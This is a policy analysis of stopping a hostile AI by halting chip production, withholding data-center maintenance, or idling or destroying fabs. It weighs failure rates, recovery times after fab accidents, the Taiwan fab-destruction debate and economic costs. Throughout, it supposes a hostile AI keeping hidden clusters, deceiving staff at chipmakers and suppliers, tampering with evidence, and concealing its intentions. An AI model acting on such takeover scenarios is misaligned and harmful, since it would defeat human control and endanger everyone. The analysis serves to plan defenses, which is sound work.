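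A failure in shared equipment can disable far more chips at once. Delta's entire system went down eight times during the period that Cui and colleagues studied, never because of a GPU error. Network problems caused three of the outages and file-system errors caused two. Another two were for maintenance, and the last followed a tornado that disturbed the power supply. A cooling failure can also affect many chips, because the newest AI servers depend on pumps that circulate liquid through whole racks, and chips slow down or switch themselves off when they overheat. Withholding parts and staff would therefore probably reduce computing power noticeably well before chip failures did, perhaps within months at a badly prepared site.

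It is uncertain how soon a large AI data center would fail without staff, because companies do not normally leave one unattended. In the closest thing to a test, Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel cylinder filled with nitrogen in 2018 and put it on the seabed off Scotland. Over two years without any maintenance, the servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparable group on land. Microsoft thought that the dry nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into the servers might explain the difference. These were ordinary servers that gave off far less heat than today's AI racks, and Microsoft had designed the cylinder to need no maintenance. Even so, the experiment shows that a data center can keep running after the staff leave if someone has planned for it.

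Some maintenance also requires no physical work. At Delta, one memory error continued for 17 days because there was no monitoring system to trigger a reset. An AI that controlled its own servers could watch for such errors and restart the machines. It would need people or robots to replace a pump, but not to deal with the most common faults in the Delta records.

A data center can also keep spare capacity. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large system needs 5 to 20 percent more GPUs than its work requires so that it can keep running when some fail. At 9 percent yearly losses, a 5 percent reserve would be gone in about six months, but a 20 percent reserve would last nearly two years. Without maintenance, a hostile AI would find it harder to train a successor long before it became unable to run. Large training runs need thousands of chips to work together without interruption, whereas copies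 of a finished model can run on separate servers, so one failure stops only one copy.

Cutting off spare parts would be harder than stopping new AI chips, because many companies make power supplies, drives, cables and fans, and ordinary data centers use them too. Zitron cites a Bloomberg report that AI chips account for only about two of Microsoft's twelve gigawatts of data-center capacity. The other ten gigawatts would be a large source of secondhand parts. An embargo would work best on parts that only AI racks use, such as the newest liquid-cooling equipment and the fast links between chips. The most powerful machines also depend most on these parts.

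Withdrawing technicians would be simpler, at least where governments have authority over the site. About 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so two governments could withdraw most of the technicians. But a government that can send a data center's technicians home can usually tell them to switch it off first. Withdrawing them makes sense as a fallback, for example if officials have lost control of a site's systems but can still keep people and deliveries away.

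If another state were protecting the AI, outsiders could not dismiss that state's technicians and would have to rely on denying it parts. If the state kept its workers and could salvage freely, its computing power would shrink by roughly 2 to 9 percent a year, as in a well-run cluster. If it also ran short of pumps, switches and power equipment, the decline could be several times faster. An embargo on both chips and parts would put much more pressure on the state than an embargo on chips alone, though the effect would still take a year or more to become serious.

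Neither measure would do much against a small hidden cluster. If helpers collected 160 H100s, enough for about ten copies of a large model, and lost 9 percent of them a year, they could still run one copy after about 24 years. A cluster that size would need perhaps fifteen replacement chips in the first year to stay at full capacity, but it could keep running without them. The helpers would mostly need ordinary parts, which they could buy secondhand without attracting attention.

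## How long production would stay stopped

Chips wear out slowly, so a halt in production would work mainly by cutting off the supply of new ones. The halt's value would therefore depend on how long the fabs stayed closed while a hostile AI, or people working for it, tried to reopen them. Reopening could take from days to a decade, depending on whether the fabs were idle, cut off from their suppliers, or destroyed.

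### Restarting after accidents

Nobody has deliberately stopped all the world's leading fabs, so accidents are the best evidence of how fast production comes back. *Slowing Moore's Law* describes four of the cases below. The other three come mainly from the companies' own announcements.

| Event | What stopped | Output lost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at a Sumitomo Chemical plant, Japan, July 1993 | The main source of a resin for packaging memory chips | At least 60 percent of the world's supply of the resin | Substitutes within a week, the plant itself after more than four months |
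| Voltage dip at a Toshiba memory plant, Japan, December 2010 | The whole fab, for under a tenth of a second | A fifth of the plant's output for the quarter, 7.5 percent of the world's | Two days to full operation |
| Earthquake at Renesas's Naka fab, Japan, March 2011 | The whole fab | Nearly three months of production | Restart in under three months, normal supply after more than six |
| Floods in Thailand, October 2011 | Plants at the center of a quarter of the world's hard-drive production | About 30 percent of world shipments in the next quarter | About 11 months |
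| Power cut at a Toshiba memory plant, Japan, June 2019 | The fab, for 13 minutes | About 16 percent of the world's flash memory for the quarter | About a month |
| Winter storm at Samsung's Austin fab, Texas, February 2021 | The whole fab | About 71,000 wafers | About six weeks |
| Earthquake in Taiwan, April 2024 | Part of TSMC's production | About $92 million after insurance | Over 70 percent of machines within ten hours, all within three days |

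A short interruption can lose a fab weeks of output because it holds about three months of unfinished work, and a sudden stop can ruin many of those wafers. Toshiba had its plant running fully again two days after the 2010 voltage dip but still lost a fifth of the quarter's production. An owner who closes a fab on government orders could avoid this loss by finishing the wafers already in the line. If the owner has to scrap them, the gap in supply lasts about three months longer than the order, so a six-month halt would leave about nine months without finished wafers.

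Samsung's shutdown in Austin is the closest of these cases to an ordered halt. The storm left Texas short of electricity, and the local utility told Samsung and other large users to stop. Samsung had some warning, but the plant went without its usual utilities for days and needed about six weeks to get back to nearly normal output. A fab on standby, with its air filters and pumps running, should restart faster, and an abandoned one should take longer.

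TSMC's recovery from an earthquake in 2024 shows how quickly a well-prepared owner can restart. The earthquake was Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, but it did not damage the company's critical machines. A weaker earthquake in January 2025 struck closer to some of TSMC's main fabs and cost the company more, about NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million). In both cases, TSMC expected to make up most of the lost production within months.

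Panic buying caused most of the damage from the 1993 fire. Within four weeks, the open-market price of memory rose from $39 a megabyte to $89, although the industry had already found plenty of other resin. Large companies with long-term contracts paid much smaller increases. Memory stayed scarce until the end of 1995, but a shortage had been developing before the fire, and other causes kept it going. A government that announced a halt in AI chip production would probably set off similar panic buying. Buyers would then move chips into private storerooms just when investigators were trying to locate them all.

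After the Thai floods, hard-drive prices took much longer to recover than output. The data-storage company Backblaze was paying about four cents per gigabyte in September 2011. The price rose as high as six cents and did not return to four until September 2013. Gwern estimates that the floods set the industry back two years, and found no later burst of progress to make up for the lost time. The floods were not the only cause, since mergers had meanwhile cut the number of hard-drive makers to three and buyers were moving from desktop computers to tablets. AI chipmakers would also have far richer customers urging them to catch up. Even so, the episode is a reason to expect that growth after a halt would resume from a lower level, with no quick return to the old trend.

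All these companies had help from the rest of the industry. Carmakers and suppliers sent as many as 2,500 people a day to help Renesas repair its Naka fab. Customers of a damaged plant could also buy from its rivals. A worldwide halt would remove the rivals' output, and if all fabs restarted at once, they would compete for the same suppliers' engineers. But a fab that closed in an orderly way would have nothing to repair.

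None of the fabs in the table stood idle for a year, so the accidents are a poor guide to a long halt. During a long halt, machines would age and staff would find other work. Yadav and Reason, who compared Taiwan's options for protecting its fabs in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, put TSMC's workforce at about 73,000. An owner could keep many of those workers on the payroll for a few months, but probably not for five years without government money.

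### Withholding servicing and supplies

A fab that lost its suppliers would keep running for a while. According to Silicon Canals, each extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine needs a new mirror about once a year, and nobody installs or maintains these machines without ASML's engineers on site. Yadav and Reason think the machines might not work well for even a day without someone looking after them. But a fab's own staff do much of that daily work, so the yearly mirror replacement is probably a better guide to how long a fab could run without ASML. Spare parts in stock would extend that time, and a breakdown would shorten it.

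The effect on a fab depends on which supplier withdraws. Pham and Scholten (2026) point out in *The Chain of Peace* that no country can make advanced chips alone. Design software comes mainly from the United States, South Korea and Europe, lithography machines from the Netherlands and Japan, and specialty chemicals from Japan. They conclude that losing any one of these inputs would break the whole supply chain.

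Past disruptions to the supply of materials suggest that this claim is overstated. Ukraine supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon until Russia invaded in 2022. Prices soared, but chipmakers used their stocks and found other sources. In September 2024 a hurricane closed the mines in North Carolina that produce most of the very pure quartz used to make silicon wafers. The larger mining company restarted within about two weeks, and no chip shortage followed. Pham and Scholten's argument is much more convincing for EUV machines, since only ASML makes them.

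One Chinese chipmaker has already lost part of its servicing. In October 2022, new American export rules led several American toolmakers to pull their staff out of Yangtze Memory, China's largest maker of flash memory. The company kept producing and went on to release more advanced chips. It did not depend on EUV machines and could turn to Chinese and Japanese suppliers, so a refusal by every supplier would hurt a leading fab much more. But the case suggests that output would decline unevenly over many months while the owner looked for substitutes.

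Suppliers can end this kind of halt quickly by resuming deliveries and visits. Its main advantage over idling the fab is that the owner cannot end it alone. An AI that controlled the managers of a chipmaker in Taiwan would also have to win over or deceive a company in the Netherlands to restart production.

### Rebuilding after destruction

TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said that building in Arizona takes at least twice as long as in Taiwan, which implies less than two years there. A finished building may not save much of that time. Intel stopped work on Fab 42 in Arizona in January 2014, after about $1 billion of construction. Work resumed in 2017, and the fab reached full production in 2020.

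A leading fab now costs more than $20 billion. TSMC's 2025 plan for Arizona allowed $165 billion for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center, and *Slowing Moore's Law* cites an estimate of over $32 billion for the company's next generation of technology. Money would be a much smaller obstacle to rebuilding today than when Gwern doubted that a contract chipmaker could survive the loss of one or two fabs. He was comparing fab costs with TSMC's 2010 revenue of $14 billion, and its 2025 revenue was about $122 billion.

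Building a fab also depends on workers outside the chip industry. In June 2026, a strike by concrete truck drivers disrupted work on large fab sites in South Korea (Chen, 2026, *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*). People who wanted to stop a hostile AI from rebuilding could refuse to work at this stage too, and a building site is harder to disguise than an order for chips.

Lithography machines would limit how fast the whole industry could recover. ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025 and about 300 from 2018 through 2025. If governments destroyed every leading fab but left ASML alone, replacing those machines at the 2025 rate would take

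300 ÷ 48 ≈ 6 years

Replacing all of ASML's machines would take about four and a half years if ASML raised its output by 20 percent a year. Yadav and Reason say TSMC owns half of the machines. Replacing only that half would take about three years at ASML's 2025 rate of output, if nobody else received any.

A hostile AI that wanted only AI chips could recover much sooner than the whole industry. AI chips accounted for about 11 percent of leading-edge wafers in 2025. At that share, the AI would need roughly 33 of the 300 machines, and ASML makes that many in about eight months. If the share has since risen to a quarter, replacing the 75 machines needed would take about a year and a half. These figures are rough, because memory makers use some of the 300 machines and an AI would also need memory and packaging plants. But they suggest that building and equipping a fab, which takes two to four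 years, would delay recovery more than the supply of machines would.

Scher and colleagues' estimate of a decade or more therefore applies only if governments also shut down the companies that make the tools. If ASML and its suppliers keep operating, destroying the fabs probably delays AI chips by a few years. Governments could extend the delay by stopping new lithography machines from leaving the Netherlands, which doesn't require destroying anything.

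The loss of experienced staff could add years. Japan's chipmakers had fallen many generations behind when a group of Japanese companies, with government support, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make the most advanced chips. Rapidus had large subsidies, IBM's technology and access to ASML's machines, but still didn't plan to start mass production until 2027. A country rebuilding after a worldwide halt might have none of that help, though it could hire former fab workers if they were still willing and remembered enough.

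### Older fabs and China

A halt at leading-edge fabs would leave older ones running, and they could make slower AI chips. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, used a 12-nanometer process that does not need EUV machines. The chip does about an eighth as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100. Yadav and Reason estimate that training a leading model on chips from older processes might cost up to 10 or 20 times as much as on the newest ones, and possibly less. That would deter a business but might not deter a government or an AI with no alternative. Still, engineers would need a year or more to adapt a modern design to an older process, and the chips would also need a supply of fast memory.

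Leading-edge production is also spreading beyond Taiwan. In July 2026 TSMC announced that it would invest another $100 billion in the United States. Taiwan's government responded that it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology on the island (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026). The Arizona fab already makes chips advanced enough for AI, so closing only the plants in Taiwan would leave some production running, and the share made elsewhere will grow.

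China is the largest source of AI chips outside the American-led supply chain. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies for its Ascend AI chips in 2026. If each die is worth about 0.4 of an H100, that is

1,600,000 × 0.4 = 640,000 H100-equivalents

or about 2 percent of the 33 million that the world may have added in 2026. Actual output may differ from the plan, especially because China has had trouble making enough high-bandwidth memory.

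If everyone else stopped, Chinese production of 640,000 H100-equivalents a year would not replace the chips that broke worldwide. An annual failure rate of 2 percent would remove a million from a world stock of 50 million. If China holds a tenth of that stock, its own computing power would still grow by about 13 percent in a year, before breakdowns. A halt without China would therefore work fairly well for a year or two against AI systems spread around the world, but less well against one that the Chinese state protected. If Chinese output doubled every year, it would exceed 5 million H100-equivalents in 2029.

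How long China could keep up such growth depends largely on lithography. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A worldwide halt that lasted into the 2030s could leave China as the only country still improving its fabs.

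The American government suspects that China may already have one of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. The Commerce Department told ASML so in June 2026, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China (Techzine, *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*). DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that nobody has published evidence for the accusation, and that ASML considers it nearly impossible to move one of its machines unnoticed, let alone run it. A single machine would add little production, but Chinese engineers could learn from it.

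### The debate over Taiwan's fabs

Policymakers have publicly debated disabling leading fabs in only one setting, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The best-known proposal is McKinney and Harris's *Broken Nest* (2021), published in the US Army War College's journal. They argue that the United States can no longer rely on threatening a war over the island. A Chinese analyst told them that China's forces aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 to respond. McKinney and Harris therefore propose making Taiwan not worth conquering by having it threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. Losing the fabs would cripple Chinese industry, because China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020.

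Such a threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would do Taiwan little good. The threat might prevent an invasion, but if it failed, destroying the fabs would only add the loss of Taiwan's main industry to the loss of its independence. China's leaders can work this out in advance. McKinney and Harris recognize the problem and suggest an automatic mechanism that would take effect once Taiwan had confirmed an invasion. They also cite Sweden, which threatened to wreck its own iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. Germany never did, but Sweden sold it ore for most of the war, so the threat may not have been the reason.

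Yadav and Reason doubt that the threat would work even if China believed it, since unification matters more to China's leaders than chips do. They also expect destruction to hurt Taiwan's morale and give other countries less reason to help. China could claim that it had tried to save the industry and that the "separatists" had chosen to destroy it. As a last resort, they find limited disabling of equipment more credible than destruction. They think an evacuation of key engineers is unlikely, partly because it would cut Taiwan's own production during the war, and they expect international sanctions to weaken over time. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* also objects to *Broken Nest*, arguing that Taiwan's forces need advanced chips for their missiles, so an embargo on chip sales to China would be better than destruction.

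Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea. In October 2022 Bloomberg reported that American contingency plans included evacuating TSMC's engineers and, in the worst case, destroying its plants. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said this destruction was unnecessary, Taiwan News reported. He argued that even if China owned TSMC, the company could not continue production without ASML's machines and other foreign supplies.

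The idea came up again in May 2023, when US congressman Seth Moulton said at a conference that the United States should tell China it would "blow up" TSMC after an invasion. Taiwan's defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, replied that his forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility (Taiwan News). Moulton had also said that he was describing ideas under discussion, not recommending the policy, and Taiwan's premier complained that a clip circulating in China had taken the remark out of context, according to FTV News (2023). The episode suggests that an ally's threat to destroy a country's main industry can alarm that country more than it alarms the enemy.

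In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded, and that ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could do this. The companies declined to comment, so outsiders do not know how long a disabled machine would stay out of use or who could restore it. When a country faces invasion, a threat to disable its machines remotely is more believable than a threat to demolish its factories, because a foreign supplier could disable them and would suffer much less from the result.

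The debate continued in August 2026. 蕃新聞's *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, reviews the history and describes a Beijing-based commentary account's plan for TSMC after unification. The account promises secure property rights, management free of political interference, access to China's large market and a share of the benefits for ordinary Taiwanese. Whatever these promises are worth, whoever wrote them understood that a conqueror would need TSMC's staff and owners to cooperate. The report also cites the earlier view of Taiwan's economics ministry that shortages of materials and unstable power would soon paralyze the fabs in a war.

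That ministry sounds more confident about peacetime. In July 2026 Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026) reports that the ministry defended the resilience of Taiwan's chip supply chain. The two positions are compatible if the fabs can withstand a short disruption but not a long blockade, and the accidents also support this explanation.

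### Where the comparison with AI fails

Taiwan's threat is meant to influence China's decision, so China has to know about it and believe it. A halt against a hostile AI could succeed without influencing the AI's decisions, because it would keep chips from the AI. Whether the AI believed in the halt beforehand would matter less, and announcing it could encourage stockpiling. Deterrence might still work against an AI that had long-term goals and knew it would need the fabs for years, but such an AI could hide its intentions better instead of giving them up.

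An invasion fleet is also much easier to recognize than an AI takeover, so an automatic mechanism is far more dangerous in the AI case. A false alarm could destroy the fabs for nothing, and an AI that could tamper with the evidence might trigger the mechanism or prevent it from working.

Losing TSMC would also hurt China much sooner than it would hurt a hostile AI, because Chinese factories need a constant supply of new chips.

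Chen's argument about the golden hen only partly applies to an AI takeover. He could count on ASML to refuse deliveries because China's army could not reach the Netherlands. AI systems, however, might be working inside TSMC, ASML and the governments that oversee them at the same time. A refusal by suppliers would then protect people only if some of the staff who decided on deliveries could not be deceived or bribed.

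A threat to destroy fabs is in one respect more believable against an AI than against a country invading Taiwan. People in an occupied Taiwan would still need jobs and income, which gives their government a reason to spare TSMC. A government convinced that people were about to permanently lose control of the world would have little reason to save a chip company. But it would have to be nearly certain, and the evidence in a suspected takeover would probably leave it much less sure.

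### Undoing a halt

The accidents and construction times above allow rough estimates of how long each measure would stop production. The third column gives the time until fabs could process wafers again, and finished wafers would follow about three months later.

| Measure | When output stops | Time to restart if people cooperate | What a hostile AI's helpers would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idling with upkeep | At once, or within three months if fabs finish their wafers | Days to weeks | The owner's order, or control of the site and its staff |
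| Idling without upkeep | The same | Weeks to months, perhaps over a year after long neglect | The same, plus repairs |
| Withholding servicing and supplies | Gradually, over weeks to a year or more | Weeks | Suppliers in several countries |
| Destroying leading fabs | At once | Two to four years for AI chips, six or more for everything | New machines, tens of billions of dollars, builders and skilled staff |

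An idle fab is the easiest to reopen, but doing so in secret would be difficult because thousands of workers would have to return and trucks would have to deliver chemicals and wafers. The greater danger is an open restart that looks legitimate because a deceived or frightened government has announced that the emergency is over.

Governments could guard against this by combining measures. If a fab's own government kept it idle and foreign governments also banned deliveries and servicing, several governments would have to reverse their decisions before it could restart. The equipment would remain repairable if the alarm proved false. The combination would last longer than idling alone and cost far less than destruction, though it would be only as reliable as the least compromised of those governments.

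North Korea's nuclear program shows the limits of partial measures. In 2007 the country agreed to disable its plutonium plants at Yongbyon in ways that would take about a year to reverse, and in 2008 it demolished the reactor's cooling tower. After relations broke down, it was extracting plutonium again in 2009 and restarted the reactor in 2013. Disabling the plants bought time and made the reversal easy to notice, but it could not stop the government from restarting them once it changed its mind.

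Destroying a fab would stop production for longer than idling it. But a government that idles a fab can still destroy it later, so idling is the better first step under uncertainty. This works only while the government controls the plant, and it may have lost control by the time it most needs to destroy the fab.

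## What it would cost

Restarting the fabs after a false alarm would not bring back the output lost in the meantime. No published study estimates that loss for a deliberate worldwide halt. The nearest substitutes are forecasts of a war or blockade that cuts off Taiwan's chips, and the losses that carmakers suffered in the chip shortage of 2021. After adjustment, they suggest roughly these costs for a one-year halt:

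| Size of the halt | Loss of world output in the first year | Main source of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips only | 1 to 3 percent | Falling investment and share prices |
| All advanced chips | 4 to 6 percent | Phones, computers and servers that nobody can build |
| All chips | 10 to 15 percent | The same, plus cars, machinery and electrical equipment |

Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) compares a 5 percent fall to the downturns of 2008–09 and the COVID-19 pandemic.

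### Lost chips without the war

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of world output. Only part of that comes from missing chips, because the scenario also includes an end to trade between the two countries, disrupted ports across East Asia and a financial panic. Its scenario of a blockade of Taiwan is a closer comparison to losing the chip factories, because it involves no fighting and most of the damage comes from the loss of chips. Bloomberg Economics estimates the cost of that scenario at about $5.9 trillion, or 5.3 percent of world output.

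Even the blockade estimate includes new tariffs of 50 percent between the United States and China and 25 percent between China and America's allies. A milder scenario, with those tariffs at 25 and 5 percent and no serious chip shortage, costs the world 0.2 percent. The blockade's tariffs are two to five times as high, so they might account for 0.4 to 1 percentage point. The chip shortage and investors' fears would then account for the remaining 4-plus points.

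The model assumes that factories cut production in line with their supply of chips. A blockade would remove 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31 percent of simpler ones. Output of phones and other advanced electronics therefore falls by 60 percent, and output of cars and home electronics by 30 percent. The model then adds losses among suppliers, such as the metal firms that sell to carmakers.

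A rough calculation converts this into the cost of a halt. The industries that use chips directly produce almost $6 trillion a year. If advanced electronics makes up a third of that, the blockade's direct loss is

6 × (1/3 × 60% + 2/3 × 30%) = $2.4 trillion

Halting all advanced chips would completely stop production of advanced electronics but spare most other products, for a direct loss of $2 trillion. If advanced electronics makes up half of the $6 trillion total rather than a third, the halt would cost $3 trillion and the blockade $2.7 trillion. Either way, the two cost about the same. Halting all chips would put the whole $6 trillion at risk, a little over twice the blockade's direct loss, which implies a total loss of 12 or 13 percent of world output.

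Bloomberg Economics' own worst case is similar, with a loss of more than 15 percent if all chip-dependent production stopped during a war. An earlier version of the study, from 2024, put the loss at 14 percent. Both figures include the effects of war.

These estimates may be too high because companies find ways around shortages. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports the International Monetary Fund's calculation that closing the Strait of Hormuz would have cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points in 2026 if nobody had adapted. Rerouting, stockpiles, extra production elsewhere and a lower need for oil reduced the loss to about 0.3 points. But after a worldwide chip halt, there would be no production elsewhere to turn to.

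The chip industry's own estimate is higher. In 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, commissioned a report from the consulting firm McKinsey. According to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, the report found that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American economic output by 11 percent and China's by 16 percent. In Bloomberg Economics' blockade scenario, the losses are only 3.2 and 8.9 percent. The association's members stood to receive subsidies for building fabs in the United States, so they had a reason to welcome a high estimate, although they kept the report private.

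### The car-chip shortage

During the 2021 chip shortage, carmakers lost far more in sales than the missing chips would have cost. They had canceled chip orders early in the pandemic, and when demand for cars recovered, the fabs were busy with other customers' orders. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would lose production of 7.7 million vehicles and $210 billion in revenue that year. S&P Global Mobility later put the number of lost vehicles at more than 9.5 million, about a tenth of normal output. AlixPartners' figures work out to about $27,000 in lost revenue per vehicle, while the chips in a typical car cost several hundred dollars.

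Carmakers adapted by saving chips for their most profitable models and leaving out features such as heated seats. Several still made record profits by charging more, so buyers bore much of the cost. American used-car prices rose by about 40 percent in the year to January 2022.

The revenue lost in the chip shortage was only about 0.2 percent of world output. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of a full halt, because chip factories ran at full capacity throughout the shortage and carmakers lacked only some of the chips they needed.

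### How shortages would spread

Manufacturers would run out of chips at different times. Bloomberg Economics expects a blockade to exhaust inventories within weeks, while the McKinsey report found that many of the biggest American technology companies could operate for several months. Both could be right, since large companies can afford bigger stocks. The US Commerce Department found that the typical buyer's supply of key chips fell from 40 days in 2019 to less than five in 2021. An orderly halt would give manufacturers more time than a blockade, because fabs could first finish the wafers already in production, about three months' worth.

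Phones would probably be the first consumer product to disappear from shops if production of all advanced chips stopped. In its estimates for the Bloomberg Economics report, Bloomberg Intelligence says that losing Taiwan's output in a war could cut smartphone sales by as much as 80 percent once shops had sold their stock. It expects personal computer makers to lose only 30 to 40 percent of their revenue, mainly because Intel supplies over 70 percent of PC processors. A worldwide halt would close Intel's fabs too, so PC makers would lose much more.

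Cars depend mostly on older chips, so production could largely continue unless the halt covered all fabs. If it did, assembly lines would begin shutting down as soon as the first essential chip ran out, as they did in 2021.

Medical and grid equipment needs relatively few chips, but going without it is more dangerous than going without other products that use them. Mickle reports that Taiwan makes a third of the basic chips used in products such as cars, cell towers and pacemakers. The last chip shortage delayed ResMed's breathing machines and Itron's electricity meters. Governments could reserve existing stocks for hospitals and utilities, which would probably get them through the first months. The danger would grow as hospitals and utilities ran out of replacements for broken equipment.

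Most existing products would keep working, as would existing AI chips. A family that cannot buy a new phone can usually use its old one for another year, so the fall in output overstates the immediate hardship. Replacements become harder to put off as products age, so a five-year halt would be much more than five times as painful as a one-year halt.

### An economy that rests on AI investment

Halting only AI chip production would avoid most of these shortages, but it would stop the AI investment boom. The six largest cloud companies will spend more than $850 billion on AI this year, 83 percent more than in 2025, according to *32万亿美元市值背后* (凤凰网, 2026). That is about 0.8 percent of world output. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that US investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter, by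 the first official estimate. Without AI, American companies' investment in equipment would have been shrinking early this year, according to an analysis described in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026).

It is harder to measure how much of America's growth depends on AI, because the government does not track AI spending separately and much of the equipment comes from abroad. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen, proposes a method that adjusts for imports. They estimate that AI contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the economy's 2.1 percent annualized growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that in the third quarter, AI-related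 imports subtracted about as much from growth as AI investment added. A halt would therefore reduce American output less than the spending figures imply, and much of the loss would fall on the countries that make the hardware.

Some workers and materials would also become available for other uses. The economist Dean Baker argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that the boom is taking them from the rest of the economy. He points to businesses that cannot find construction workers and to computer prices rising at an annual rate of 13.1 percent. But laid-off data-center builders would need time to find new work, and few companies would start new projects in a crisis.

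Investors would react before any manufacturer ran short of chips. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) reports that 41 AI-related companies made up almost 49 percent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, in October. On November 5, American shares lost about $3.2 trillion on fears that the Democrats' election victory would slow data-center construction, according to an estimate reported in *AI investment fears drive global stock sell-off* (Hürriyet Daily News). Prices recovered slightly the next day.

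Analysts at the bank UBS thought pauses in construction could threaten about 30 percent of the data-center capacity expected in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). A halt would threaten nearly all of it. If stock-market losses grew in proportion, they would exceed $10 trillion. Economists often assume that people spend about three cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose, which would mean $300 billion less spending, or about 0.3 percent of world output. Adding this to the lost investment gives about 1.1 percent of world output, near the bottom of the range for an AI-only halt.

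The top of the range allows for a credit crisis. Technology companies had sold $296 billion of investment-grade bonds this year by mid-October, and smaller data-center developers have borrowed heavily at higher rates. Some borrowers would own buildings they couldn't fill with chips, which might ruin them. But companies that already owned chips could charge more for them, which might rescue some borrowers. If defaults spread to banks, the loss could be well over 3 percent.

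### Would consumers notice an AI-only halt?

Krueger's claim that consumers would lose little except AI is plausible for the supply of goods. The big American designers use only about 11 percent of leading-edge wafers, so production of phone and computer processors could continue almost as before. Memory might become easier to buy, because manufacturers could convert some of the factory space used for AI's high-bandwidth memory to ordinary memory over several months. In 2026 TSMC had $1 billion worth of finished iPhone chips waiting because Apple could not get enough memory to assemble the phones, according to TechSpot's *Tsmc articles*.

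That benefit depends on which production governments stop. Soto and colleagues note that Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory in phones and computers. If governments closed memory fabs to make sure no AI memory was produced, they would also cut off the supply of memory for phones, computers and cars. To avoid that, inspectors would have to stop the stacking of AI memory while allowing production of ordinary memory. Closing advanced packaging lines would do less harm to consumers because AI uses most of their capacity, though some network equipment also depends on them.

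Fabs that lost their AI orders might raise prices for everyone else. Higher prices would do far less damage than a chip shortage, and a forecast of the effect of chip tariffs suggests that they would be bearable. *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, estimates that a 25 percent tariff would reduce American growth by 0.19 percent in the first year and 0.60 percent in the tenth.

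Consumers would notice the halt mainly through their savings and jobs. Bloomberg reviewed more than 70 pension funds and found that technology companies made up about 44 percent of their share investments, according to 凤凰网. People who use AI at work would also face higher prices or rationing as demand outgrew the capacity of existing chips.

### Who would lose most

Taiwan and South Korea would suffer most from an AI-only halt in proportion to their size. Demand for AI could help Taiwan's economy grow by more than 10 percent this year (Han, 2026, *Taiwan 2026 GDP could top 10%, says Minister of Economic Affairs*). A halt could wipe out most of that growth. Samsung and SK Hynix account for nearly half the value of South Korea's main stock index (IANS, 2026, *AI rout prompts KOSPI to tumble below 5,000 after US midterm elections*). The day after the American sell-off, the index fell 6 percent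 and SK Hynix fell 10 percent (Park, 2026, *Black Friday*).

A wider halt would also hit countries that build products around chips. In Bloomberg Economics' blockade scenario, China loses almost three times as large a share of its output as the United States does. Carmaking countries such as Germany would suffer if older fabs closed. IMF economists say the AI boom is offsetting the damage from high oil prices (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*), so a halt now would remove that support during an energy crisis.

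People would also lose some of their means of defense. Any halt in production would leave trustworthy AI systems short of new chips. A halt to all chip production would also stop the supply of new missiles, drones, radios and radar once manufacturers had used up their stocks of chips. Worse, organizations that feared an AI had tampered with their computers could not buy clean replacements. A hostile AI that needed drones or robots would face the same shortage, but it could wait for people to run out first.

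### When the cost would be worth paying

A government could weigh these costs against the danger with a simple rule:

act if p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that the suspicion is right, and r is how much a halt would reduce the chance of catastrophe if it is. L is the loss the halt might avert, and C is its cost. Suppose that C is 10 percent of a year's world output and L is 50 years' output. Then p × r must exceed

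0.1 ÷ 50 = 0.2%

The table gives the lowest chance of being right that would justify each halt. For an AI-only halt that cost 2 percent of a year's output, that chance is 0.04 percent.

| Cut in the chance of catastrophe (r) | Halt costing 10% of a year's output | Halt costing 2% |
|---|---|---|
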